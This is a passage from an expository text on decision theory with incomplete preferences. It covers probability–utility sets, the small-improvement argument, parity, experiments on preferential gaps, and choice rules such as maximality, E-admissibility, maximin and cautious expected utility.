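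Two people, Ann and Ben, illustrate the difference. They agree that a week in Rome is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. Ann thinks the government has a 0.2 probability of winning and values a weekend by the sea at 0.2. Ben's figures are both 0.8. They must choose between two gambles that depend on the toss of a fair coin:

- Gamble F gives them the weekend on heads if the government wins, and a 20 per cent chance of Rome on tails.
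- Gamble G gives them Rome on heads if the government wins, and nothing on tails.

If the government's chance is p and the weekend is worth u, then F is worth ½pu + 0.1 and G is worth ½p.

| Standard | p | u | Value of F | Value of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Ann's belief, Ben's taste | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Ben's belief, Ann's taste | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
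| Midpoint of Ann and Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Ann and Ben both prefer F, so a set that contains only their two pairs yields a preference for F. With separate sets, the agent must also consider Ben's belief combined with Ann's taste, which favours G, so it has a preference gap. Nau observes that separate sets arise naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities independently, but that they lack a compelling basis in axioms. Pairs seem to describe a group better, because each member's beliefs and values belong together. It is less clear why only some combinations should count for a single agent whose doubts about the election are unrelated to its doubts about the seaside.

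### Why the set of pairs is not convex

The last row of the table shows that if Ann and Ben compromise by averaging both numbers, the resulting agent prefers G to F, even though they both prefer F to G. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose two people who maximise expected utility have different probabilities and different utilities, and they rank at least two prizes the same way. Then their own two probability–utility pairs are the only ones that respect all their shared strict preferences. The set of such pairs is therefore not convex, because it contains no points between the two.

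With a single probability distribution, by contrast, we can add any weighted average of the agent's utility functions to the set without changing its preferences. If Ann and Ben both had p = 0.5, the values of F and G would depend only on u and would change in a straight line as u moved from 0.2 to 0.8, so any gamble that was better at both ends would also be better in between. When p and u both vary, the value of F depends on their product, and the average of two products generally differs from the product of the averages. For Ann and Ben, pu is 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34, but at the midpoint, where p and u are both 0.5, pu is 0.25.

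Suppose we average Ann's and Ben's values for each gamble instead of averaging p and u. This respects their shared preferences. If both value F more than G, F also has the higher average, here 0.27 against 0.25. But no single probability of a win and single utility for the weekend can produce all these averages. A bet that gives Rome if the government wins has an average value of 0.5, and a bet that gives the weekend in the same case has an average value of 0.34. Given a win, the weekend is therefore worth 0.34/0.5, or 0.68. The corresponding bets on a loss have average values of 0.5 and 0.16, so given a loss the weekend is worth only 0.32.

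Neither Ann nor Ben thinks that the election affects how good the weekend would be. The average makes the weekend's value seem to depend on the election because Ben, who likes the seaside, gives a government win a higher probability than Ann does. Unequal weights have the same effect unless either Ann or Ben gets all the weight.

The lack of convexity also makes the mathematics harder, because the usual proofs use separating hyperplanes, which require convex sets. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extended the agent's incomplete preferences step by step until they became complete, and collected all the possible completions. They mention that one could preserve convexity by restricting the rule that shared preferences must stand, but are unwilling to do this.

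A single agent's beliefs and values can constrain each other in surprising ways too. An agent in one of Seidenfeld and colleagues' examples faces three states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and a middle prize worth u on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. Among other things, it prefers:

- betting on state 3 to betting on state 2, with the best prize at stake, so p₂ < p₃;
- having the middle prize for certain to winning the best prize in state 3, so p₃ < u;
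- winning the middle prize in state 3 to winning the best prize in state 1, so p₁ < p₃u.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, these inequalities imply that 1 < p₃(2 + u) < u(2 + u), so u must be greater than about 0.414. The agent must therefore prefer the middle prize to a 40 per cent chance of the best one, even though it never compared the middle prize with a lottery of known probability.

### Outcomes whose value depends on the state

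A utility function is state-dependent if the value of an outcome depends on which state is true. This is often realistic, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain, but it makes beliefs hard to tell from values. Bewley's agent, for example, bought the election ticket below $0.30 and sold it above $0.50. Its probability for the government winning might range from 0.3 to 0.5. Or it might have a definite probability of 0.5 and be unsure how much a dollar would be worth under that government. If a dollar after a win is worth between 3/7 and 1 times as much as a dollar after a loss, the agent's buying and selling prices are the same.

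The problem arises even for agents with complete preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if state-dependent utilities are allowed, any probability distribution that gives positive probability to the same states can represent the agent's preferences, with utilities adjusted to compensate. Anscombe and Aumann single out one distribution by adding an axiom of state-independence, which requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state it considers possible. Exactly one representation then has a utility function that does not vary with the state, but choosing that representation is a convention. Nau points out that the agent might value everything twice as much in one state as in another and still satisfy the axiom, so no choices could reveal whether the resulting probabilities are its real degrees of belief.

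Without completeness, the state-independence axiom does not even guarantee that probability–utility pairs can represent the agent's preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues show this by starting with the strict preferences shared by two pairs. One pair has a probability of 0.1 for state 1 and a utility of 0.1 for the middle prize, and the other has 0.3 and 0.4. They then add that the agent strictly prefers the middle prize to a 10 per cent chance of the best prize, and a 40 per cent chance of the best prize to the middle prize. Under each pair, one of the added comparisons is a tie, so neither pair fits the extended preferences. No other pair fits the original ones. Yet the extended preferences satisfy all the axioms, including state-independence. The functions that represent them are the averages between the two pairs, which are state-dependent.

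Seidenfeld and colleagues responded by adding a fifth axiom and settling for utilities that are almost state-independent. Nau avoids this example by starting from weak preference, but he finds a further difficulty. The usual axiom extends a ranking of two lotteries from one state to the others, and an agent with many gaps in its preferences may have few such rankings to extend.

In Nau's example, an act yields the worst prize in state 1, the middle prize in state 2 and the best prize in state 3. The agent gives each state a probability of at least 0.1, finds the act at least as good as a 50 per cent chance of the best prize, and makes two more complicated comparisons. Every probability–utility pair that fits these judgements gives the act an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the usual axioms imply only that it is worth at least 0.5. Nau removes this difference with a stronger version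 of state-independence, which also extends rankings that appear only as parts of larger gambles. Probability–utility pairs alone can then represent the agent's preferences.

Seidenfeld suggested another solution, inferring a preference whenever the axioms rule out its opposite. In the example, the agent cannot consistently prefer a 54 per cent chance of the best prize to the act, so under this rule it would have to prefer the act. Nau accepts that the rule might be useful, but denies that rationality requires it. If an agent's preferences are complete, ruling out a preference for one option establishes that the other is at least as good, but the point of dropping completeness was to let an agent leave two options unranked.

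## Does such an agent have an unknown utility function, or none?

An agent represented by u₁ and u₂ has a preferential gap between law (A) and poetry (B), but the representation theorems do not explain why. At least four different situations would produce the same pattern of preferences:

- The agent has a single utility function and does not know which one it is.
- It is indeterminate which function is the agent's, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.
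- The two careers are incomparable in value, or they compare in some way other than better, worse or equally good, and the agent's preferences reflect this.
- The agent has several aims, such as financial security and creative work, and no rate at which it would exchange one for another.

An agent that does not know its own utility function can try to find out what it is, and might hedge in the meantime, but an agent with no rate of exchange has nothing to discover. Philosophers have mostly discussed these two possibilities by asking which option is better, not which one the agent prefers, but most of their arguments apply to both questions.

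### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that gaps are real is the small-improvement argument. According to *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022), Ronald de Sousa first used it against the completeness axiom in 1974, and Joseph Raz later gave the most influential version about value. Raz compared careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. In Ruth Chang's retelling, neither career is better than the other, and raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars does not make music the better career. But if the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made music better.

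The argument has three premises, which we can state with law (A), law at slightly lower pay (A−) and poetry (B):

1. The agent prefers neither A− nor B to the other.
2. The agent prefers A to A−.
3. The agent does not prefer A to B.

If the agent had no gap between A− and B, it would be indifferent between them by the first premise. Since it prefers A to A−, transitivity would require it to prefer A to B, which contradicts the third premise. So the agent has a gap between A− and B.

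*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that one can also argue for gaps from a small worsening, or from a small change that leaves the agent indifferent. In the paper's example of a neutral change, a music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts. She has no preference between the first and an opera, but she prefers the second to the opera. If indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, so her preferences must have a gap there.

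Each version needs a slightly different part of transitivity. The argument from improvements requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z also prefers X to Z. The argument from worsenings requires that an agent who is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

Someone who wants to keep completeness can therefore give up some transitivity instead. The agent might prefer A to A− but be indifferent between B and each of them. Van Hees and colleagues point out that these preferences are complete and contain no cycle of strict preferences, so there is still an option the agent finds at least as good as every other. They conclude that the small-improvement argument does not prove that the agent has a gap.

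But these complete preferences violate Suzumura consistency, which requires that if a chain of weak preferences runs from one option to another, the agent does not prefer the second to the first. Here the agent finds A− at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, yet it prefers A to A−. Van Hees and colleagues prove that, in cases with this structure, an agent satisfies the condition exactly when it has a gap somewhere among the three options. They argue that if Suzumura consistency is sufficient for rational choice, these cases are a problem only for agents without gaps. Its sufficiency is doubtful, however, because it does not prevent an agent with gaps between A and B and between B and A− from swapping A for B and then B for A−.

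### Might the agent simply not know?

Another reply is that the premises describe an agent as having no preference when it only doesn't know which preference it has. An agent may prefer law to poetry, or poetry to law, without being able to tell which. If u₁ is its real utility function, it prefers A− to B, and if u₂ is, it prefers B to A−, so the first premise is false either way.

As we saw earlier, no other single utility function fits all three premises either. An agent unsure of its own function could find each premise plausible, but the premises cannot all be true of that function.

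This shows that ignorance could explain the agent's hesitation, but not that a hidden ranking exists. Dorr and colleagues argue from how comparative expressions work in ordinary language that there is always a ranking. They defend a principle called Comparability, which implies that if two papers can be assessed for quality at all, one is at least as good as the other. They claim the same for every comparative, including comparisons of how much someone likes or admires things.

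Dorr and colleagues' main evidence is that certain inferences sound valid. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" seems to imply that Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's. If the papers could be incomparable, the first claim might be true and the second false. The inference sounds just as good with words such as "admire" and "beautifully", where people weigh several considerations, and even with made-up adjectives. They think the best explanation is that Comparability is valid.

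They also argue from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. This would make gaps hard to maintain. In a series of law careers at ever lower pay, one career is the last good one, and the next is not good. If poetry is a good career, it is better than the law career that is not good, and if poetry is not a good career, it is worse than the last good law career. Poetry therefore cannot be incomparable with both, even though they differ only by a small pay cut. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that rely on this principle.

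Even if Comparability is valid in ordinary English, it is less clear what follows for an agent with a utility set. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can give comparative expressions special meanings that violate the principle. For example, logicians sometimes call one proposition "at least as strong as" another when it entails it, and in many pairs of propositions neither entails the other. A decision theorist can likewise define "at least as preferred" to mean "at least as good on every function in the set". The argument from ordinary language may show that people don't usually mean this by preference, but it doesn't show that the agent has a further ranking of A and B that the set leaves out.

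### Vague preferences

Two options can also be comparable when it is indeterminate which one the agent prefers. On this view, each function in the set is one acceptable way of making the agent's preferences precise. "The agent prefers law to poetry" is true on u₁ and false on u₂, so it is neither determinately true nor determinately false. But on every function, the agent either prefers one of the careers or is indifferent between them, so its preferences are determinately complete. As Dorr and colleagues note, the linguist Ewan Klein gave a similar account of comparisons of cleverness in 1980.

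The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Imagine gradually raising the salary in law. Poetry is better when the salary is very low, and law is better when it is very high. Suppose the two are incomparable over some range in between. It seems vague where this range ends, so at some salary it should be indeterminate whether law is better than poetry. But poetry is not better than law at that salary.

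Broome then appeals to his "collapsing principle". In Dorr and colleagues' formulation, if y is not more F than x, and it is not determinately false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y. Law is then better than poetry at that salary, so the case was not borderline. Either the range of incomparability has sharp boundaries, which is hard to believe, or there is no such range and the comparison is merely vague. This is awkward for anyone who takes a utility set literally, because its gaps have sharp boundaries.

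Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that nothing is incomparable, but they reject his collapsing principle. In their counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown to a bronze statue, and at some point it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include only part of the crown, which is clearly wrong. Several philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but Dorr and colleagues find the alternatives less plausible than Comparability itself.

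### Incomparability, parity and conflicting aims

Raz accepts the conclusion of the small-improvement argument. On his view, if neither of two options is better, and a third is better than one but not the other, then the first two are incomparable. He thinks there is no hidden fact about which is better, and no other way their values compare.

Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang 1997) argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable, because they can be compared in more ways than people usually suppose. She later described options related in this additional way as "on a par".

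Her best-known argument for parity starts by comparing Mozart with a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. Now imagine a series of slightly better sculptors that ends with Michelangelo. If one small improvement can never make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Critics can object that arguments from many small steps are unreliable, since similar reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never turns a heap of sand into something that is not a heap.

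Whether two options are incomparable or on a par makes little difference to an agent's preferences, because the agent has a preferential gap either way. Dorr and colleagues therefore count Chang as a defender of incomparability in their sense.

In his 1986 book *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi attributed hard choices to conflicts between an agent's own values that it has not resolved when it has to act. Such an agent need not believe that one of the competing ways of evaluating its options is correct and that it doesn't know which. It has not settled on any of them, and each remains permissible until it does.

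*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes a character in this position. Mira loves marbles for their smoothness and matchsticks for the promise of flame. She would happily give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she is stuck when offered four matchsticks for two marbles. Five matchsticks for two marbles would be a better offer, yet she is just as stuck. Lederman thinks many people face choices like this between careers, colleges or houses. It does not seem to them that more thought or psychoanalysis would reveal that their values favour one side.

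Such introspection is not conclusive, because people can be wrong about their own minds. But anyone who says that Mira has an unknown utility function needs to explain what makes one exact exchange rate hers. Neither her feelings nor the trades she is willing to make seem to determine one. Conflicting aims also fit the career example most naturally, since u₁ and u₂ represent different weights on income, security and creative work.

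### Putting probabilities on the functions

An agent that thinks it has one unknown utility function might assign probabilities to the candidates and choose the option with the highest average utility. This makes its preferences complete, but the agent first needs to put the functions on a common scale.

Suppose it gives probability q to u₁ and 1 − q to u₂, and counts each unit of u₂ as k units of u₁. Law is 6 units better than poetry on u₁ and 6 units worse on u₂, so the agent prefers law when

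6q > 6k(1 − q), or equivalently k < q/(1 − q).

If the agent is 80 per cent confident in u₁, it prefers law when k is below 4 and poetry when k is above 4. q and k can't be inferred separately from its choices, because those depend only on the ratio of k(1 − q) to q. High confidence in u₁ and a high k can lead to the same choices as lower confidence and a lower k.

There are several natural ways to choose a scale, and they give different answers. The table below gives each function a probability of one half.

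| How the agent sets the scale | Average for A | Average for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 and A− is worth 0 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| The best of the three careers is worth 1 and the worst 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | Law |
| The same, with unemployment added as a fourth option | 0.63 | 0.85 | Poetry |

Unemployment is worth −10 on u₁ and 2 on u₂, so it is the worst option on both. The agent would never choose it, yet adding it to the list changes the choice from law to poetry because it stretches the range of u₁ much more than the range of u₂. As a fraction of the range, the difference between law and poetry falls from 1 to 0.3 on u₁, but only from 0.86 to 0.75 on u₂.

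The problem remains even if one of the functions is the agent's own. An agent that learns that either u₁ or u₂ is correct still needs some further basis for comparing their units, such as a benefit that it thinks would matter equally whichever function is correct. An agent with conflicting aims faces a deeper difficulty because it has no exchange rate between those aims, and choosing a common scale and weights would mean inventing one.

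### What an agent feels and what it chooses

Whether an agent has gaps also depends on what counts as a preference. Lederman, citing the economist Michael Mandler, distinguishes psychological preference, which is how a person feels about or judges the options, from revealed preference, which is what the person chooses. Psychological preference can plausibly be incomplete. But someone with two job offers and a deadline will take one or neither, so her choices may look complete however torn she feels.

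If she had a settled exchange rate, different ways of asking about it should give the same answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses psychological research in which two methods give systematically different answers. One method asks people to choose between two options described on two criteria. The other describes the first option fully, leaves out one figure for the second option, and asks people to supply the figure that would make them indifferent. People may have no settled rate, or one of the methods may distort the rate they have.

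### Experiments on preferential gaps

Experimenters face the same difficulty, because a subject who has to choose will choose something even without a preference. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) describes in detail how the experiment with bets and mixtures got around this by offering a third option. In each of 21 decisions, subjects could bet on either of two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. They chose a winning colour, and drawing a ball of that colour paid €15. The first urn's composition was known and changed by five balls from one decision to the next, from all red to all black. A colleague who was not otherwise involved had filled the second urn in secret. The third option was "I am indifferent between the two urns", and if subjects selected it, a fair random device would choose for them.

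To find out why subjects repeatedly chose the third option, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the second urn with a sure payment. Subjects then hardly ever chose the third option more than once. This suggests that the pattern had something to do with the unknown probabilities and was not just carelessness.

In their 2015 paper, Cettolin and Riedl described the pattern as inconsistent with complete preferences. By 2019, they claimed only that it was inconsistent with complete preferences that also satisfy Certainty Independence, an axiom which says that mixing two options with the same lottery of known probability does not change how the agent ranks them. An agent whose preferences are complete but violate this axiom might like having a random device choose, because this hedges against the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to distinguish this explanation from incomplete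 preferences. The refusals to pay for the mixture, described earlier, are evidence against a general liking for randomisation.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked subjects more directly about gaps in their preferences. The main sample of 639 people, recruited online, compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". An algorithm used the rankings to predict which of two other gambles each subject would prefer, and the subject could receive that gamble as payment. The algorithm did not use the "don't know" answers, so subjects had a reason to rank only the gambles they felt able to rank.

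About 39 per cent of subjects gave this answer at least once, and those who did gave it in an average of 3.3 out of 50 comparisons. Across all subjects, it was given in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76 per cent of subjects gave it at least once.

Nielsen and Rigotti attribute the gaps mainly to tastes rather than beliefs. Among subjects who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent reported a gap, compared with 43 per cent of those who were unsure. The proportion did not change when the experimenters told subjects the probability. This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's result for sure payments, but both results could be correct, because a subject who reports gaps in 3 per cent of comparisons would report, on average, fewer than one gap in 21 decisions.

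The subjects also made the same comparisons in a version that required them to rank one gamble higher, and 95 per cent of them reversed at least one strict preference they had stated in the other version. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as indirect evidence of gaps, and only 2 per cent of subjects showed neither direct nor indirect evidence. The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because one reversal is enough to count. If subjects reversed themselves by accident in just 6 per cent of comparisons, independently each time, about 95 per cent would do so at least once in 50. However, the reversals were most common on the questions where other subjects most often answered "I don't know", which is a better reason to think that they reflect gaps.

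That answer still does not distinguish between having no preference and having one that is hard to identify. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects why they had given it, 75 per cent said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17 per cent said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) provides evidence on both sides. Some subjects in its experiment could put off choosing, and for most of those who did, transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard utility maximisation did. There was also some evidence that subjects who always had to choose learned their preferences through introspection, without new information. They may have been discovering preferences they already had, or forming new ones as they chose.

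## Which options may such an agent choose?

The agent may still have to choose between careers in law (A) and poetry (B), whatever explains the gap between them. The most familiar rule for rational choice, optimality, permits an option only if the agent finds it at least as good as every other available option. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, this can rule out every option. When law and poetry are the only options, optimality permits neither, because the agent finds neither at least as good as the other. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, objects that an agent should normally be permitted to choose either of two incomparable options.

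To compare the rules that might replace optimality, suppose the agent could also become a teacher (C), and both of its utility functions assign teaching a value of 6.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: law | 10 | 4 |
| B: poetry | 4 | 10 |
| C: teaching | 6 | 6 |

The two functions disagree about every pair of careers, so the agent has a gap between any two of them. It has to make a single choice.

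### Maximality

Maximality permits any option to which the agent prefers no other available option. From a menu S,

the agent may choose x ⟺ there is no y in S that it prefers to x.

The agent still prefers one option to another when all the utility functions in its set U agree on that ranking. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, traces the name "maximal" to Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The statistician Peter Walley later adopted the rule for agents with sets of probabilities.

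Maximality permits all three careers. If law at slightly lower pay (A−) were also an option, maximality would exclude it, because A is better on both functions.

### E-admissibility

Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, is stricter. It permits an option only if the option has the highest expected utility (hence the E) on at least one function in the set, where the set includes all weighted averages of its members. If conv(U) is U together with these averages,

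the agent may choose x ⟺ for some v in conv(U), E_x[v] ≥ E_y[v] for every y in S.

Suppose u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w. Law is then worth 4 + 6w, poetry 10 − 6w, and teaching 6. Law is best when w is at least 1/2, and poetry is best when w is at most 1/2. The better of the two is always worth at least 7, so teaching is never best and E-admissibility excludes it.

Including the averages can change which options the agent may choose. If teaching were worth 8 on both functions, it would still not be best on u₁ or u₂, but it would be best on every average with w between 1/3 and 2/3. As we saw earlier, adding averages to a set leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. A rule based only on the functions listed in the set, here u₁ and u₂, could therefore permit different options for two sets that represent the same preferences.

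Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, therefore study choices from larger menus as well as preferences between pairs. They allow sets that leave out some averages, and prove that any two different sets of probabilities permit different choices from at least one menu. In the career example, if teaching were worth 7 on both functions, all three careers would tie at equal weights, and at any other weights law or poetry would beat teaching. The agent could then choose teaching only if its set contained the equal-weight average. Its preferences between pairs of options would not reveal whether the set contained that average.

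An option can also be best on one function even though the agent prefers another option to it. For example, when the law career with more time for writing (D) is available, the agent prefers D to A, but A is still best on u₁. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) handles a similar problem by first discarding every option that another option beats in some state and at least equals in all the others. If we likewise discard A when D is available, every E-admissible option is also maximal, and the two rules agree on any menu of two options.

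### Levi's case against maximality

Levi thinks maximality discards relevant information. He compares two decisions, each with three options. In the first, one bet wins $55 if a certain hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, another bet does the reverse, and the third option is not to bet. In the second, each bet wins only $45 and loses $55. The agent's probabilities for the hypothesis range from 0 to 1, so it has gaps between all three options in both decisions, and maximality permits all of them. But in the first decision, at every probability, at least one bet has a positive expected gain, so not betting is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. In the second, both bets have an expected loss when the probability is near one half, so E-admissibility permits not betting.

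Levi also describes the difference between the rules using complete rankings. An option is maximal if it comes top in some complete ranking that respects the agent's preferences between the available options. It is E-admissible if it comes top in a ranking that one of the agent's expected utility functions produces. A ranking of teaching, then law, then poetry contradicts none of the agent's preferences between the three careers, but no weighting of u₁ and u₂ produces it.

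E-admissibility, however, permits teaching when the only alternative is law, and when the only alternative is poetry, but not when both are available. Teaching beats law when w is below 1/3, and it beats poetry when w is above 2/3. With all three on the menu, poetry is best when w is below 1/3, and law is best when w is above 2/3. An agent with a single utility function could not choose in this way, since an option that is best in each of two menus is also best when they are combined. Levi replies that choosing an E-admissible option means only that it is best by one of the standards the agent has not ruled out, and doesn't commit the agent to judging it best overall.

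### Levi's second test

Law and poetry are both E-admissible. Levi allows the agent to apply a further test, S-admissibility, which selects the E-admissible options with the highest "security level". Security level can be defined in several ways, but Levi takes it to be an option's lowest expected utility. Law and poetry both have a lowest expected utility of 4, so the agent may still choose either. Teaching has a higher security level, but it is excluded because it is not E-admissible.

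If only law and teaching are available, both are E-admissible, and the second test selects teaching. If poetry also becomes available, the agent may choose law, which it previously had to reject in favour of teaching. Levi accepts such reversals. In his view, the agent considers security only when expected utility cannot settle the choice, and this expresses a secondary value, not a judgement that teaching is the better career. He does not require this test, and agents may use a different one.

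### Maximin, minimax regret and averages

Maximin uses security as the only test. The agent chooses the option x in S with the highest value of

min E_x[u], taken over all u in U.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its best-known axiomatic treatment in 1989, for agents with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Those agents take the minimum over the distributions. In the career example, maximin selects teaching, whose lowest value is 6.

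Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, considers how far each option falls short of the best one available. The regret of x on u is

max E_y[u] − E_x[u], with the maximum over all y in S,

and the agent chooses the option whose highest regret is lowest. Law has a regret of 0 on u₁ and 6 on u₂, and poetry has 6 and 0. Teaching has a regret of 4 on both, so the rule selects teaching.

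An option's regret, unlike its maximin value, depends on which other options are available. Suppose a career in finance, worth (16, 0), becomes available. The highest regrets are now 6 for law, 12 for poetry, 10 for teaching and 10 for finance. Adding finance makes the agent switch from teaching to law, even though it doesn't choose finance.

Finally, the agent could use a fixed weighted average of its functions. With equal weights, law and poetry tie at 7 and teaching scores 6. No choice of weights would make teaching the best option, since any option that is best on some weighted average is E-admissible and teaching is not.

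### What happens when the scale changes

Multiplying every value of u₂ by ten leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Law is then worth (10, 40), poetry (4, 100), and teaching (6, 60).

| Rule | Original numbers | u₂ multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Law, poetry or teaching | Law, poetry or teaching |
| E-admissibility | Law or poetry | Law or poetry |
| E-admissibility, then security | Law or poetry | Law |
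| Maximin | Teaching | Law |
| Minimax regret | Teaching | Poetry |
| Equal-weight average | Law or poetry | Poetry |

Maximality does not change, because it only compares values on the same function. E-admissibility does not change either, because it covers every possible weighting. Law and poetry now tie at a weight of 10/11 on u₁ rather than 1/2, but law is still best above that weight, poetry is still best below it, and teaching is never best.

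The other rules compare values on u₁ with values on u₂. After the change, every career has its lowest value on u₁, so maximin ranks careers by u₁ and selects law. The change also makes differences on u₂ much larger than differences on u₁, so minimax regret and the average depend mainly on u₂ and select poetry.

Maximin also depends on where each function's zero is set. Adding 10 to every value of u₂ gives law (10, 14), poetry (4, 20), and teaching (6, 16), and maximin again selects law. Regrets stay the same, because the best option on u₂ also gains 10. The equal-weight average rises by 5 for every career, so law and poetry still tie. The agent needs a common unit for its functions to use any of these three rules, and to use maximin it must also know which levels on one function correspond to which levels on the other.

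### Why this matters less for beliefs

This problem doesn't arise when only the agent's probabilities are uncertain. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with the same structure as the three careers. Restated in terms of the election, the first ticket is worth 1 if the government wins and 0 if it loses, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 0.4 either way. The agent's probabilities for a win range from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality permits all three tickets, but E-admissibility excludes the third. Maximin selects the third because its lowest expected utility is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for each of the others.

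If we multiply the agent's utility function by ten, all the expected utilities grow by the same factor, because every distribution applies to the same utility function. The tickets' lowest expected utilities become 2.5, 2.5 and 4, so maximin still selects the third ticket. We can't multiply just one of the distributions by ten, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. The result assumes that every gain is measured on the same scale, which Troffaes makes explicit by using "a fixed state-independent utility scale". Levi's 1999 paper also takes the utilities as given, so his test of security is easier to justify there than in the career example.

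An agent with several utility functions has no such shared scale, because we can rescale each function separately. We could give every function the same highest and lowest values, but the result would depend, as with averages, on which options we used to set the scale.

### Cautious expected utility

For lotteries over sums of money, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, developed a cautious rule that avoids the problem of scale. A lottery's certainty equivalent on a utility function is the sure sum that is exactly as good as the lottery on that function. The agent calculates a certainty equivalent on each of its functions and values the lottery at the smallest one:

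V(p) = min u⁻¹(E_p[u]), taken over all u in U.

Suppose an agent is unsure whether to value x dollars at x or at √x, and has to choose between $30 and a lottery with an even chance of $100 or nothing. The lottery's certainty equivalent is $50 on the first function and $25 on the second, so the agent values it at the lower of these, $25, and takes the $30. Multiplying the second function by ten makes no difference, because the lottery is still as good as $25 on that function.

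Maximin would also choose the $30 at first, since its lowest expected utility is about 5.5 and the lottery's is 5. Multiplying the second function by ten changes these minimums to 30 for the $30 and 50 for the lottery, so maximin then chooses the lottery.

An agent with cautious expected utility chooses a lottery over a sure sum only if the lottery is worth at least that sum under every one of its utility functions. If the functions rank the two options differently, it takes the money. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that their rule can also result from cautiously completing an incomplete preference. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) uses the same combination of caution and uncertainty about which utility function to apply to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once one owns them.

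The rule needs a yardstick, such as money, that every function ranks the same way, and it favours whichever option supplies the yardstick. To apply it to the careers, we could ask what salary would make law exactly as good as each of them. Suppose each step in pay, up or down, changes a career's value by 1 on both functions. On u₁, teaching is then as good as law after four pay cuts, and on u₂ it is as good as law after two raises. Poetry is as good as law after six cuts on u₁ and after six raises on u₂. Law needs no change in pay on either function, so it has the highest minimum and the agent chooses it. If we use the pay of poets as the yardstick instead, the agent chooses poetry for the same reason. Cautious expected utility therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of scale with a choice of yardstick. Money is an obvious yardstick when every outcome is a sum of money, but there is no equally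 obvious one for careers.

### If the agent can toss a coin

Suppose the agent can also let a fair coin decide between law and poetry. This gamble has an expected utility of 7 on both functions, so the agent prefers it to teaching. Maximality then excludes teaching, so it permits the same careers as E-admissibility.

This holds more generally. We can plot each option as a point, with its u₁ value on one axis and its u₂ value on the other. Gambles between law and poetry fill the line from (10, 4) to (4, 10), and teaching, at (6, 6), lies below it. If an option is not best on any weighting, it lies inside the region that the gambles fill, and some gamble is better on both functions. Conversely, if an option is best on some weighting, no gamble between the other options can beat it on every function, because on that weighting the gamble's value is an average of values no higher than the option's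 own.

For the version with probabilities, Seidenfeld and colleagues cite David Pearce's 1984 theorem that if an option isn't best under any probability distribution, some mixture of the available options is better in every state. Walley showed that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options whenever the menu includes all mixtures and the set of probabilities is closed. Schervish and colleagues found that the two rules can still differ when the set is missing part of its boundary.

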